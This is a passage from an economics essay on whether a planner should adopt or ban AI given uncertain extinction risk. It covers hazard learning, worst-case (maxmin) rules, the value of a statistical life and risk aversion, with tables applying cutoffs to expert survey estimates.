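With log utility and an uncertain hazard, welfare falls for about 20 years, returns to its starting level after about 40 and then rises without limit. The chance of extinction never exceeds 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is safe, while the value of surviving keeps growing. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the AI is safe. After 20 such years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 50 to 31 percent, and the expected hazard from 2 to 1.2 percent a year.

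This planner would not start if they applied the test v(c₀) ≥ g/δ to the average hazard. But the test covers only the first step and misses gains that come decades later, as it does with a known hazard and a γ of 0.5. A planner therefore has to calculate welfare over the whole range of running times before ruling anything out.

With γ = 2 the planner should still not start. Even unlimited wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, which can't make up for a chance of extinction that approaches one half. But uncertainty can lengthen the run if AI is probably safe. At a known hazard of 0.4 percent, this planner runs AI for 13 years. If there is instead a 90 percent chance that AI is safe and a 10 percent chance that the hazard is 4 percent, the average hazard is the same, but the planner does best to run AI for about 21 years.

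The log planner can still choose a long run of AI when the lower of the two possible hazards is above zero. If the hazards are 0.1 and 3.9 percent, the best run is about 940 years, with an 80 percent chance of extinction. If they are 0.5 and 3.5 percent, the planner should stop at once. The choice between a ban and centuries of AI therefore depends on how low the hazard might be, and experts can hardly tell 0.1 percent from 0.5.

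The result also depends on Jones's simplification that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If people instead live through the years in which AI runs and discount the future at 4 percent, running AI forever is worth 151.6 and a ban is worth 150. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, the ban is worth 162.5 and is clearly better.

A test that revealed the hazard in advance would be valuable even to the planner with γ = 2, who would otherwise ban AI. That planner could use AI if it turned out to be safe, which would raise expected welfare from 6 to almost 6.5.

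### Planning for the worst case

A government may also decide that it can't choose a single probability. It can then take a range of plausible probabilities, evaluate each policy at the probability that is worst for that policy, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

In the one-off gamble, the worst case for adoption is the highest probability in the range, while a ban is worth the same at every probability. The planner therefore bans AI whenever the highest plausible risk is above the cutoff, however unlikely it is that the risk is that high. In the running-time example, the worst case is a 4 percent hazard, so the planner stops immediately for any γ of 1 or more. A planner with log utility who averages over the two hazards would never stop.

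A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) uses a general version of this rule, in which a larger weight on the worst case means more caution. With equal weights, the planner compares the middle of the range with the cutoff. Minimising the largest possible regret, which is the welfare lost by not having chosen the other policy, gives the same answer.

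The next table applies these rules to the December 2024 survey, whose answers had quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent and ranged up to 100 percent (Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*). The cutoffs come from earlier examples. The first is for 10 percent growth with γ = 2, the second is the 15.8 percent above, and the third is for the same growth and γ as the first, but with halved mortality.

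| Probability the planner uses | Cutoff 4.9% | Cutoff 15.8% | Cutoff 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, 1% | adopt | adopt | adopt |
| Median, 10% | ban | adopt | adopt |
| Middle of the range from 1% to 25%, 13% | ban | adopt | adopt |
| Mean, 18.3% | ban | ban | adopt |
| Worst case up to the upper quartile, 25% | ban | ban | adopt |
| Worst case among all answers, 100% | ban | ban | ban |

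The last row illustrates the most common objection to worst-case planning, which is that its recommendation depends on whose probability estimates count as plausible. Including a single respondent who is certain of catastrophe is enough to produce a ban.

A second objection is that a ban can have a worst case too. In the earlier example, the future without AI was worth 100. Suppose pandemics or wars that AI would prevent could reduce that value to 60, and the probability that AI causes extinction could be as high as 50 percent. The worst case is then 75 with AI and 60 with a ban, so the cautious planner adopts AI. Worst-case planning leads to a ban in most of these models because they treat a world without AI as safe.

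Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) point out in *Robust Robustness* that many rules that are best in the worst case are "simple but fragile", because they lose their guarantee if the truth is only slightly outside the range the planner considered. For example, a regulator might block every AI system that scores 50 or more on a danger test, because in the worst case it has considered, harmful systems score exactly 50. If some harmful systems score 49, the rule lets all of those through. Ball and Kattwinkel propose widening the range to include all nearby possibilities, which in the models of AI policy would often make the planner even more cautious.

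Mudekereza's own paper examines how a planner should combine experts' beliefs when all of them may be somewhat wrong, and does not argue for a ban. Its opening example is a policymaker who has to regulate AI while experts disagree. A planner who wants a robust policy adopts one expert's belief instead of averaging the experts' beliefs. An average can describe a world that nobody thinks likely. If one expert believes AI is safe and another sees a 20 percent risk, neither believes the risk is 10 percent. Averaging is possible only under strict conditions, for example that the experts have different tastes and some of them share at least one belief.

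The government's decision therefore depends on which expert it believes. With a cutoff of 15.8 percent, a planner who adopted the median researcher's belief would allow AI, and one who adopted the upper-quartile researcher's belief would ban it.

Worst-case planning can also favour a middle course when the planner has more than two options. Gan's two promises must hold even at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out, and they lead to a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo's best worst-case rule is a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives.

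### How much is a life worth?

Economists have much better evidence for the value of a statistical life than for the probability of extinction, because they can observe how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Estimates still vary widely. The US government generally uses $10 million, according to Gilson (2026). Herzog cites a comparison of methods that gives US averages from $4.47 million to $10.63 million, depending on the statistical model. The European Commission often uses 2 to 3 million euros, and estimates for lower-income countries range from $1 million to $5 million.

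Variation within the US range for the value of a life can alone change the best policy. For someone with 40 years left who consumes $40,000 a year, valuing a life at $4.47 million makes a life-year worth 2.8 years of consumption, and valuing it at $10.63 million makes a life-year worth 6.6. In the one-off gamble with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the risk cutoff is 9.2 percent at the lower value and 4.5 percent at the higher one. In the running-time model with a known 2 percent hazard, the planner bans AI if a life is worth $8 million or more. At $4.47 million, a planner with log utility runs AI for 22 years, and one with γ = 2 runs it for 4.6 years.

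### How risk-averse are people?

γ matters even more, and the papers on AI mostly assume a value for it instead of estimating it. Jones uses values from 1 to 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses 0.7 to 2 and treats values above 1 as the realistic case. harsimony puts measured values at around 1.5. However, shares have historically earned so much more than government bonds that the standard model can explain the gap only with a γ above 10. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle, and many conclude that the model is wrong rather than that people are so cautious.

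It is easier to judge these numbers by imagining a gamble with an even chance of doubling one's income for life or cutting it by some percentage. The table shows the largest cut that someone would risk at each γ, next to the cutoff for an AI that brings 10 percent growth, with a life-year worth 6 years of consumption:

| γ | Largest income cut worth risking | Cutoff for extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
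| 0.5 | 66% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 24% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.14% |

Jones's approximation of log utility gave 35 percent instead of 36. Most people would probably find something between the second and fifth rows reasonable, but the cutoffs in those rows differ by a factor of 19. Varying the value of life across the range of US values changes the cutoff by a factor of only two.

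A planner who is unsure about γ should average expected welfare, not the cutoffs. If γ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the planner measures welfare in years of today's consumption, the cutoff is about 24 percent. That is above the 19 percent average of the two cutoffs because AI offers much more to people with log utility (γ = 1), so their gains make up most of the total. The result depends on the unit of welfare, and no observation shows how to compare the welfare of people whose γ differs.
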